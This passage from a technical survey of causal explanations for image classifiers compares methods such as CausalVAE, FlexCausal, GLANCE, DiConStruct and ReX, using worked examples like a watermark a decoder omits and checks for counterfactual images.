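Before training the rest of the model, Yang and colleagues learn $A$ from the labels alone, by minimising $\mathbb E\|u-A^\top u\|^2$ subject to $H(A)=0$. This amounts to causal discovery on a table of labels, and the causal direction it finds can depend on the units of measurement.

Suppose thickness and the noise in intensity both have variance 1, and all labels have mean zero. With the correct arrow, from thickness to intensity, the squared error is 1 for thickness, which has no cause to predict it from, plus 1 for intensity, for a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, it is 0.61 for thickness plus 1.64 for intensity, for a total of 2.25.

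| Units of intensity | Error, thickness → intensity | Error, intensity → thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Every value halved | 1.25 | 1.02 |

Halving the recorded intensities reverses the arrow, even though the pens and ink are the same. If two labels are always $-1$ or $1$, as in Yang and colleagues' face data, a single arrow between them has exactly the same error in either direction.

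Yang and colleagues' identifiability theorem doesn't settle the direction either. It assumes, among other things, that the decoder is invertible and differentiable. Under these assumptions, the factors $z$ are unique up to a separate transformation of each one, because each factor has to follow its own label. The noise $\varepsilon$ is identified only up to an invertible linear map. Yang and colleagues conclude that the graph is identifiable up to a "linear equivalent class". But $I-A^\top$ is invertible for every acyclic graph, so such a map connects any two acyclic graphs, and the class doesn't exclude any of them. They attribute the remaining identifiability to the nonlinear functions and the non-Gaussian labels. Both can help identify direction, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do so here.

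### What the labels and the graph each contribute

In the pendulum experiment, which used about 6,000 training images, setting the pendulum's angle to one value produced nearly the same angle in every picture and moved the shadow as the laws of projection require. Setting a property of the shadow did not change the pendulum or the light. Yang and colleagues also trained a conditional VAE with the same labels but no causal layer. Changing its shadow coordinates sometimes had no effect on the picture.

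They scored each model from 0 to 100 by the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how strongly the learned factors depend on the true labels.

| Data | CausalVAE | Conditional VAE | $\beta$-VAE, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 22.6 |
| Water flowing from a cup | 72.1 | 75.5 | 23.6 |
| Faces, smile | 83.7 | 78.8 | 22.5 |
| Faces, beard | 92.3 | 89.8 | 22.4 |

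Almost all of the improvement comes from the labels. The causal layer adds a few points at most, and it lowers the score on the water data. The layer may still be useful, because the maximal information coefficient (MIC) doesn't test what happens after an intervention. But because the layer contributes so little to the score, a high MIC is no evidence that the arrows in the causal graph are correct.

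For the smile data, the learned graph converged to the one that Yang and colleagues took as the truth, and for the beard data it was almost correct. The true graph for the pendulum pictures is known because a program drew them. The assumed graph for faces relies on judgements about the world, such as that smiling opens the mouth, which no experiment on the people in the photographs confirms.

### Blocks of factors and flexible noise

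Some concepts, such as the colour of a shadow, need several numbers to describe them, and these may be correlated. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) gives each concept a block of coordinates. Its encoder can represent correlated errors within a block but treats different blocks as independent. It also replaces the Gaussian noise with a normalising flow for each concept, so the noise can, for example, have two peaks if objects in the data are either small or large.

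Each block is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus noise,

$$z_k=f_k(\text{causes of }z_k)+n_k.$$

Because the noise $n_k$ is added to the function's output, subtracting that output from $z_k$ recovers the noise. The density of $z_k$ given its causes therefore equals the density of $n_k$ under the flow, so training can fit complicated noise without an extra correction term.

Another part of the loss tests interventions during training. The model changes one concept, recomputes its effects, decodes the result and encodes the image again. The loss increases if the altered concept or its effects don't have their intended values, or if any other concept has changed. The model intervenes by moving a concept along the line from the average code of images with low labels to that of images with high labels, rather than setting it to a fixed value as Yang and colleagues do. This is meant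 to keep the code in a region covered by the decoder's training data.

Jin and colleagues tested the model on 12,000 rendered images of a coloured filter and its shadow, in which the factors had distributions with several peaks. The MIC was 98.9, against 95.6 for CausalVAE. Without the flows it fell to 91.9, but without the blocks only to 98.2, so most of the benefit came from the flexible noise. On the faces chosen for age, the MIC was 41.6 and CausalVAE's was 41.8, although Jin and colleagues claim the best result on every benchmark. (CausalVAE's scores on faces are much lower here than in the original experiments, but the attributes and the sample of images were different.)

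The user has to supply the graph, so the improvement does not come from learning it. Non-Gaussian noise can help identify the direction of an arrow, as Jin and colleagues note, because only the correct direction generally leaves noise that is independent of the cause. Their model does not use this property to choose arrows, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects two concepts.

### Learning a graph without labels

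*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) requires neither labels nor interventions, but its factors are discrete, and binary in the main version. Zhang, Wang and Gu explain that the scale and order of continuous factors remain undetermined even in a linear model with a perfect intervention on every factor. Binary factors have no scale, so only their order and which state counts as "on" remain undetermined.

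Their model has one graph among the factors and another that records which factors affect which pixels. Given the factors, the pixels are independent. The main conditions for recovering both graphs are:

- Every combination of factor values has a positive probability.
- Factors are independent, or independent given others, only where the graph implies it.
- Turning a factor on moves the pixels in a known direction overall, so "on" and "off" can't be swapped.
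- Each factor affects at least three pixels, two of which we can reserve for it without reserving any pixel twice.
- The pixels that one factor affects never include all the pixels that another affects.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, the distribution of images determines the factors up to their order, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The last condition is unnecessary if the factors' effects on the log-odds of a pixel are additive.

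We can still learn the arrows among the factors only up to *Markov equivalence*, which means we can't distinguish graphs that imply the same independences. Thickness → intensity and intensity → thickness are equivalent, because neither implies any independence. But if two independent factors affect a third, the two become dependent once we know the third, like beauty and historical value in the auction. We can use this pattern to determine the direction of both arrows.

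To estimate the graph, Zhang and colleagues fit the model, sample new combinations of factor values from it, and run a standard search algorithm on the samples. The algorithm adds and removes arrows as long as this improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

In their image test, two balls may sit on the right side of a seesaw. If both are there, a ball on the left rises with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. When it rises, it nearly always reveals a fourth ball behind it. The true graph is therefore

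$$(Z_1,Z_2)\;\longrightarrow\;Z_3\;\longrightarrow\;Z_4.$$

The method recovered this graph exactly from 10,000 images, each reduced to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. Turning on one learned factor at a time mainly changed the pixels where the corresponding ball could appear.

This is an encouraging result for a method that uses no labels, but the test was favourable in several ways. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct number of factors, four, and the balls mostly occupied separate pixels. The graph also has no Markov equivalent, because the arrows into $Z_3$ can be identified from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and reversing the last arrow would make $Z_4$ a third independent cause of $Z_3$. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this test, because the fourth ball is never visible when the left ball is down, so some combinations of factor values have probability zero.

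Harder cases produced more mistakes. In simulations with 13 factors, 39 binary observed variables and 7,000 samples, the learned graphs had an average of 14 wrong, missing or extra arrows, while the true graphs had 81 arrows. With Gaussian observations, the average was 1 mistake. Handwritten digits would be harder still, because thickness and slant are continuous and their effects don't add up. For example, a thicker pen darkens a pixel only if a stroke passes nearby. The last condition would then apply and would probably fail, since a thicker pen darkens pixels around the loop as well as elsewhere.

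### Adding the classifier

None of these three models explains a classifier. To use one for that purpose, we have to attach a fixed classifier to the decoder, which gives

$$\varepsilon\;\longrightarrow\;z\;\longrightarrow\;X\;\longrightarrow\;Y,$$

and choose a measure of influence, such as a factor's total effect or its information flow.

Mutual information can no longer replace information flow for every factor, because the factors are correlated, as beards and short hair are in the face classifier. The flow also depends on whether the learned arrows are right. In the two-factor example, if a classifier ignores intensity and returns class 1 whenever thickness is above average, the flow from intensity is zero with the correct arrow but can be positive with the arrow reversed.

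If we had learned the arrow in the wrong direction, the model would thicken the stroke whenever we raised the intensity, and the flow would be 0.21 bits. We would then attribute the classifier's output to a factor it does not use.

### A graph taken from the classifier's features

In *GLANCE*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) look for causal relations among the classifier's own features. They need the output of its internal feature extractor, so the classifier is not a black box in the sense used here. They train a generator, based on StyleGAN2, to reconstruct images from these features, so it can reconstruct only the details that the features retain. They also use labels to align some of the generator's latent coordinates with known attributes such as thickness.

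They find the arrows by experiment:

1. Encode an image and change one coordinate by 1 in either direction.
2. Generate the new image, pass it through the classifier's feature extractor, and read all the coordinates again.
3. Draw an arrow to every coordinate whose average change, relative to that of the first, exceeds a threshold.
4. Remove indirect arrows. If setting the second coordinate to its new value is enough to reproduce the change in a third, keep only the arrow from the second to the third.

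If the arrows form a loop, the stronger direction is kept. Kori and colleagues interpret the resulting graph as the classifier's representation of the data-generating process.

The first step changes only one coordinate. If a second one has changed when we read the image again, the resulting arrow may mean that the classifier treats the two attributes as related, or that the generator failed to separate them. Kori and colleagues observe that changing one coordinate should not affect another if the features are disentangled. The arrows therefore reflect both the generator and the classifier's features, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

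The test on altered MNIST digits also conflicts with the graph's purpose, because it compares the learned graph with the one that generated the data. If a classifier ignored intensity, a correct graph of what it detects should differ from the generating graph, but the test would count that difference as an error.

The system also ranks the importance of the coordinates for a single image. Kori and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.97 for these explanations, against 0.92 for the best of four saliency methods. Their measure uses information flow from the classifier's features to the explanation, rather than from a factor to the output. It shows that the explanation depends on the features, but a scrambled list of importance scores would score just as high if each set of features always gave its own list.

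### Explaining the score without generating inputs

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model, called a *surrogate*, to predict both the classifier's score and a set of labelled binary concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It doesn't use a generative model of the inputs. The surrogate needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients, so the method also works for decision trees and tabular data.

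The surrogate first turns an input into one noise variable per concept, and a penalty pushes these variables toward independence. A structural causal model then computes the concepts and finally the score. In the simpler version, the log-odds of each concept are a weighted sum of the log-odds of its direct causes, plus a term for its own noise. To explain a score, Moreira and colleagues hold the noise variables fixed, set one concept to present or absent, and recompute the score.

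They call the difference a total effect, but they also say they hold the other concept predictions fixed. Taken literally, this gives the direct effect, which the arrows between concepts would not change.

The graph comes from experts or from causal discovery algorithms, and the only restriction is that the classifier's score can't cause a concept. The explanation is valid only if the concepts account for the classifier's whole behaviour and the noise variables are independent. If the noise variables are dependent, something unmeasured connects the concepts.

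Moreira and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects warblers in bird photographs and two that detect fraudulent purchases. They report that the surrogate matches the classifiers' scores more closely than other concept-based methods do. In one version, however, the surrogate's weights depend on the classifier's actual score for the input, which is the number the surrogate has to predict, so a close match in that version is weak evidence that the concepts explain the score.

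The method also never queries the classifier about a changed input. Suppose birds with a yellow belly always have a black throat, and the classifier responds only to the belly. The surrogate could attribute the classifier's score to the throat and still match that score for every photograph. An image of a bird with a yellow belly and a pale throat would expose the mistake, but we would need an image editor or a generative model to make one.

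### The world, the data or the classifier?

An arrow from smiling to an open mouth could describe faces, a table of labels, or what a classifier has learned. The five graphs differ in which of these they describe.

| Method | Source of the graph | What the arrows describe |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Learned, initially from labels alone | Dependences in the labels |
| Jin and colleagues | Supplied by the user | The user's beliefs about the world |
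| Zhang and colleagues | Learned from unlabelled data | Dependences in the data, up to Markov equivalence |
| Kori and colleagues | Interventions through a generator | The classifier's features and the generator together |
| Moreira and colleagues | Experts or causal discovery | Between concepts, the world or the data; into the score, the surrogate's imitation of the classifier |

A graph learned from data matches the true causal structure only under further assumptions, above all that no hidden variable affects two factors. For example, none of these methods would discover that a writer's pressure affects both thickness and intensity if they had labels only for those two factors.

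One way to find out what an arrow describes is to replace the classifier and keep the data. The first three graphs can't change, because they were made without a classifier. Kori and colleagues' graph should change if the new classifier has learned different features. Moreira and colleagues ran causal discovery separately for each classifier, including the two that detect fraud. If the arrows between concepts differed for those two, at most one graph could correctly describe how the purchases came about.

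## Does the explanation describe the classifier or the generative model?

If a graph stays the same when we replace the classifier, it doesn't describe the classifier. Latent factors raise a similar doubt, because we query the classifier only on images the decoder generates. We can decode and query to test whether changing a factor changes the output on generated inputs. But to conclude that the classifier relies on that aspect of real inputs, we also need the generated inputs to contain whatever the classifier responds to in real ones, and nothing else that affects its output.

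### A watermark that the decoder leaves out

Suppose that half of a set of images of 3s and 8s, regardless of the digit, have a faint watermark that raises the brightness of four pixels in one corner from 0 to 0.1. The classifier ignores the digit and returns 8 whenever the average brightness of these four pixels is above 0.075.

An ordinary VAE with a Gaussian decoder and a pixel variance of 0.1 gets a higher ELBO by leaving this watermark out of its latent code, however large the decoder is. Without that information, the decoder does best by drawing the four pixels at 0.05 in every image, which adds $4\times0.05^2/(2\times0.1)=0.05$ nats per image to the reconstruction loss. A code that reliably recorded the watermark would add at least $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats to the divergence penalty.

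The classifier then returns 3 for every generated image, so no latent factor has any influence, alone or in combination. This result is correct for the generated images, but the watermark completely determines the output for real images.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' influence term can help the decoder learn to draw the watermark, because a decoder that drew it for positive $\alpha$ and left it out for negative $\alpha$ would gain up to 0.69 nats of influence. But the decoder can learn this only from the classifier's gradient, which is zero at a brightness of 0.05 if the threshold is sharp. If the classifier responded gradually, the decoder might well learn to draw the watermark. Methods that train the generative model without the classifier, such as Pawlowski and colleagues' and Dash and colleagues', have no such term.

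Newer generators can lose details too. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compress each X-ray with an encoder before changing it. They acknowledge that any detail the encoder discards cannot be recovered.

### Comparing original and re-encoded inputs

To detect the gap, we encode and decode each real image $x$ without changing any factor, then run the classifier on both $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$. In the example, half of the images have a watermark, and the classifier's output changes from 8 to 3 for all of them.

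Average accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose a more realistic classifier labels digits correctly, except that it returns 8 for any image with a watermark. Suppose also that only 100 of 1,000 images have a watermark, and that the decoder blurs some thin loops until they look open.

| Images | Number | Output for the original | Output after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s without a watermark | 450 | 3 | 3 |
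| 3s with a watermark | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| 8s with a thin loop | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| Other 8s | 450 | 8 | 8 |

The accuracy is 95% in both columns even though re-encoding changes 10% of the outputs, because it corrects 50 wrong outputs and makes 50 correct ones wrong. The 2020 accuracy test could miss this change, just as it could miss the effect of thickness. Again, the solution is to count changed outputs or compare the class probabilities image by image.

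When the classifier's output changes on a re-encoded image, we can find out what the decoder lost by pasting patches of the original back in until the old output returns. The corner patch is enough for the 3s with a watermark, but we need the patch containing the loop for the 8s with a thin loop.

The test has to use the decoder's own image. Pawlowski and colleagues add the pixel differences between the original and its reconstruction back to each counterfactual. This preserves the watermark, so re-encoding changes nothing, but the explanation still can't show the watermark's influence on the classifier because no factor controls it.

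Even perfect agreement would not prove the explanation right. If every 8 had a watermark and no 3 did, the decoder could draw the watermark along with the loop. The outputs would agree for every image, and changing $\alpha$ would change the loop, the watermark and the output together. A viewer would probably attribute the change in output to the loop, which is much easier to see, even if the classifier was using the watermark. We would need an image with only one of the two to find the mistake.

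### What the capacity certificate covers

The certificate of capacity that a large influence $\mathcal C$ provides rests on a short calculation. Imagine someone who knows $\alpha$ and guesses the classifier's most probable output. If the guess is wrong with average probability $\pi$, then at least $2\pi$ bits of uncertainty about the output must remain. With $M$ classes, the remaining uncertainty is $H(Y)-\mathcal C$, which is at most $\log_2M-\mathcal C$, so

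$$\pi\le\tfrac12\,(\log_2M-\mathcal C).$$

For the clothing classifier, this gives the error of just under 5% that we saw earlier, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the causal factors can explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

The calculation averages over codes drawn from the prior and images generated by the decoder, so the conclusion holds only for generated images. For the classifier that reads digits unless a watermark is present, the generated images contain no watermark, so a loop factor could determine the output completely and the bound would be zero. But if we encoded the 1,000 original images and predicted each output from $\alpha$, we would be wrong for the 100 images in the middle rows of the table. Measuring the error on real inputs in this way takes little extra work and avoids the problem.

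A low value is also hard to interpret. In the first watermark example, $\mathcal C$ is zero and the bound is 50%, which rightly suggests that something is missing. But adding filters to the decoder wouldn't help, because leaving the watermark out gives a higher ELBO. The bound can also be loose. If a two-class classifier returns the same class 90% of the time, $\mathcal C$ can't exceed 0.47 bits, so the bound can't fall below 27% even if $\alpha$ determines every output. Using $H(Y)$ instead of $\log_2M$ corrects this.

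### The data used for the explanation

An explanation covers only what varies in the generative model's training data. If none of those images has a watermark, the re-encoding test can succeed for every image while the explanation omits any effect a watermark has on the classifier. The training data should therefore come from the setting where people will use the classifier and include the unusual cases they worry about.

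Generators can also fail when the population changes. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, trained six generators on scans of people aged 55 to 96, then tested them on people aged 12 to 28. They used each generator to change the volume of one brain region and measured how far the result was from the target volume, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the ventricles, a plain VAE's average error rose from 0.028 to 0.488. A hierarchical VAE, which has latent codes at several resolutions, had an error of 0.082 in both groups.

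### Codes that do not match the prior

Training only partly prevents the codes of real images from departing from the independent prior that the influence term uses. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all the images. The average divergence penalty then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Only the last term penalises a mismatch with the prior, and training can leave some mismatch if that produces better images. For example, if two encoded factors are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)\approx0.51$ nats per image.

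Suppose a classifier returns class 1 when both factors are positive. This happens for 25% of codes drawn from the prior but for about 40% of the encoded ones, so sampling from the prior would measure influence on the wrong mixture of cases. A quick check is to compare how often each class occurs for real and generated inputs. A large difference shows that the two distributions don't match, but equal frequencies aren't proof of a match.

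Supplying a causal graph doesn't remove this problem. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) point out that the latent code of a conditional VAE is not the noise term of the structural causal model. The true noise may not be Gaussian, and the decoder may not separate the effects of the labelled factors.

### Combinations that never occur

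An independent prior produces every combination of aspects, whether or not the data contain it.

Monteiro and colleagues tested the effect of missing combinations by colouring the MNIST digits. In the first version of the data, the hue was independent of the digit. In the second, each digit had its own narrow range of hues. The third was like the second, except that 1% of the images had a random hue. They trained conditional VAEs on each version, changed the digit in test images of every colour, and measured how much the hue changed when it should have stayed the same. The table shows the results for one of the VAEs, as a percentage of the full range of hues.

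| Hues in the training data | Error in hue | Error after rebalancing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the digit | 1.3 | |
| Own range for each digit, 1% random | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Own range for each digit | 10.4 | 6.4 |

Rebalancing means resampling the images to make digit and hue as independent as possible. It can't create a red 8 if the data contain none, but with 1% stray colours it removed most of the error. A combination can therefore be useful even if it is rare, and rare combinations are often the informative ones. For example, to find out whether a classifier recognises cows or grass, we need cows that are not on grass.

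### Planting a bias

If we train a classifier with a known fault, we know what a correct explanation should contain. Parafita and Vitrià tested explanations this way with coloured shapes, and Goyal and colleagues did so with coloured bars. Xing and colleagues report that their counterfactual X-rays can detect shortcut learning in a medical classifier and help to mitigate it.

Their generator can change the view of a chest X-ray, meaning whether the beam entered from the front or the back. We could plant a bias by training a classifier to detect effusions (fluid around the lungs) on data where most effusions appear in one view. We would then change the view in test images and see whether the classifier's output changes.

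The test also needs a control, such as a second classifier trained on balanced data. If we show both classifiers the same pairs of images and only the first classifier's output changes, the difference must come from the classifiers. If both outputs change, the generator may have added or removed an effusion when it changed the view.

If a generator can't add a smile to a face without changing the hair, its counterfactuals will show changed hair even for a classifier that uses only the mouth. Without a control, that change is easily mistaken for evidence that the classifier has learned a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats a counterfactual that alters a non-causal feature as a possible sign of such a shortcut.

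Planting the bias at several strengths makes the test more informative, because the measured influence should grow with the bias. But success shows only that the method can find this kind of bias. The generator in the X-ray example takes the view as a labelled input, so success there is little evidence that the method can find an unlabelled cue like the watermark.

### Three checks for counterfactual images

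We usually can't observe what an image would have looked like if one factor had been different, so Monteiro and colleagues check properties that every correct counterfactual must have. Let $F(x,a,a')$ be the image a model produces when it changes the factors of $x$ from $a$ to $a'$.

- *Composition*: setting the factors to the values they already have changes nothing, so $F(x,a,a)=x$.
- *Reversibility*: changing the factors and then changing them back restores the image, so $F(F(x,a,a'),a',a)=x$. This assumes that the image determines its noise.
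- *Effectiveness*: the new image has the requested factors. A separate network, trained to read the factors from an image, usually does the checking.

Their results for digits with independent hues show that each check is easy to pass alone. The first two columns of numbers give the distance from the original image, so lower is better. The last column gives how often the new image shows the requested digit.

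| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original image | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE that ignores the original image | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Ordinary conditional VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

Repeating a check can expose problems that are hard to see after one pass. When Monteiro and colleagues applied the null change to the VAE's images ten times, their distance from the originals rose to 17.36, almost as large as the distance to a random digit with the same label and hue.

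Improving one property can also worsen another. In a test on pictures of faces, using a hierarchical VAE with 42 latent variables, changing the smile while keeping all 42 from the original image gave a composition score of 3.7 (lower is better) and an effectiveness score of 0.85 out of 1. Keeping only eight raised effectiveness to 0.93 but worsened composition to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that the three scores don't show which model is best unless one model wins on all of them.

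Sun and colleagues found the same conflict in brain scans. The plain VAE changed the volume of a chosen region most accurately but produced blurry images. The hierarchical VAE reproduced the original almost exactly, with a composition error that rounded to 0.000, but its error in changing the volume of the frontal lobe was 0.065, against 0.028 for the plain VAE. None of the six generators adequately preserved the regions that should have stayed the same. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, we couldn't attribute the change to the chosen region.

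Xing and colleagues' 2026 results have a similar weakness. After their model changed the view, the checking network detected the requested view in 99.6% of images, but its effusion prediction matched the original in only 72.6%. Three other generators scored between 70.6% and 76.2%. Some of these mismatches may be the checking network's own errors, since it is also a classifier and can learn shortcuts. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their checking network on digits with correlated hues, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, although the ranking of the generators barely changed.

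### What the checks miss

Composition is closely related to the re-encoding test. For a hierarchical VAE, *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes composition as reconstructing the input from its observed factors. The usual score measures the pixel distance between the input and its reconstruction. In the first watermark example, drawing four pixels at 0.05 instead of 0.1 adds only 0.0003 to the average error of a 784-pixel image, but it changes the classifier's output. To explain a classifier, we should also measure the distance between its outputs for the input and the reconstruction.

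A model can satisfy composition by construction. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes an image by adding up the differences between what a generator does under the new factors and under the old ones. If the factors are the same, every difference is zero and the image doesn't change, however poor the generator is. Pawlowski and colleagues' formula for counterfactual images also has this property. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) considers composition ill-defined for diffusion models that use guidance, a way of strengthening the requested factors, and doesn't report it.

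Vishnubhatla and colleagues also prove a limit on what effectiveness can measure. If two generators always produce exactly the requested factors, any score based only on those factors is the same for both. The generators could still differ in anything unlabeled. For example, one might preserve a watermark that the other erases, and the classifier being explained could respond differently to their images.

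*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, which checks whether changing several factors one after another gives the same result as changing them all at once. This could detect a generator that damages the image a little with each edit, but a generator that never draws the watermark could pass.

The checks are also harder to apply to factors without labels, such as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' $\alpha$. We could encode the changed image again and see whether $\alpha$ has the value we set. But the encoder and decoder were trained together, so the encoder might recover that value even if it means something different for real images.

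### Treating the pixels as causes

Hana Chockler, David Kelly and colleagues don't use a generative model. In their causal model, each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a mask covers it. The output variable is 1 if the classifier still returns the original class. This causal model is correct by design for masked images, because anyone can cover a set of pixels and query the classifier.

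Besides the smallest *sufficient* sets of pixels described earlier, they define *complete* explanations, which must also be necessary, meaning that the class changes when we cover those pixels and leave the rest visible. Their program, ReX, searches for sufficient sets in four steps:

1. Divide the image into four parts, cover every combination of them, and query the classifier each time.
2. Divide the parts that preserve the class into smaller ones and repeat.
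3. Start again from other random divisions, and rank the pixels by how much they contribute to preserving the class.
4. Add pixels in order of rank until they are sufficient.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* reports that computing all its types of explanation for a standard network takes an average of six seconds per image and uses no gradients.

This method can find the watermark that the VAE missed. The first watermark classifier still returns 8 if a black mask covers everything except the four corner pixels, but it returns 3 if the mask covers any of those four. The explanation is therefore exactly those four pixels.

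But the result depends on the mask. If we use grey with a brightness of 0.5 instead of black, the classifier returns 8 for a completely covered image because the corner is bright enough, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. With a black mask, the explanation is empty for every image classified as a 3, because the classifier returns 3 when there is no watermark. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations* allows the mask to be another image and defines explanations that must hold for several masks, which makes them less dependent on the choice of a single mask.

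Masked images can also be very unlike real ones. *Falcon* (2026) measured how far X-rays with a blacked-out region were from real X-rays, using a distance based on a pretrained network's features. The distance was 32.7, compared with 4.1 between two sets of real X-rays and 6.7 for images from a more careful editing method. A classifier may respond to the hard edge of a mask, just as it may respond to a generator's blur.

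Adding more of the image to a sufficient set of pixels can change the predicted class. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but revealing a few more changed the class to a young newt. For a picture of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels gave the right class with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

Like a saliency map, an explanation made of independent pixels can't distinguish a thick stroke from a closed loop in the same place. Masks and latent factors therefore fail in different ways, and using both is more informative than using one. In the watermark example, the mask would highlight a corner that no latent factor changes.

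### Can one opaque network explain another?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of explaining opaque models after training, argues that important decisions call for models that people can understand directly. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* makes the narrower criticism that generative explanations add a second opaque network, so it is hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's biases.

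Its alternative starts with a healthy scan and finds the most similar scan that the classifier classifies as diseased. It then takes the pixel values that ReX identified as responsible for that result and gradually moves the pixels in a small area of the healthy scan towards them, stopping when the classifier's output changes. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues report that the changed images stay closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods.

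This procedure doesn't require the new image to look like a real disease, which the paper presents as an advantage for finding a classifier's faults. But a change that no scanner would produce may be less useful for predicting how the classifier will treat future patients. The printed algorithm also smooths the image after the output changes and returns it without querying the classifier again. Smoothing could change the output back, so the smoothed image needs to be checked.

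The main reply to Rudin's objection is that we can check the generator's images without trusting the generator. If it produces two 3s that differ only in whether the loop is closed, and the classifier returns different digits, then the classifier is sensitive to that change, however the images were made. We can subtract one image from the other to look for hidden differences, close the loop by hand in an image editor, or look for a similar pair of real digits.

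This reply works for influences that we find, but much less well for those we don't. The claim that thickness has no effect depends on whether the decoder varied thickness properly, and the claim that nothing else matters depends on what the decoder might have left out. No pair of images can establish either claim. An auditor may need only a few well-checked images to show that a classifier uses skin colour, but a company that wants to show that the classifier doesn't use it has to rely on the generator.

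An interpretable model would avoid this difficulty if it performed well enough, because anyone could inspect what it uses. The people who build the classifier can choose such a model, but a regulator or customer who can only query the finished system has to work with explanations whose negative findings are weaker than their positive ones.
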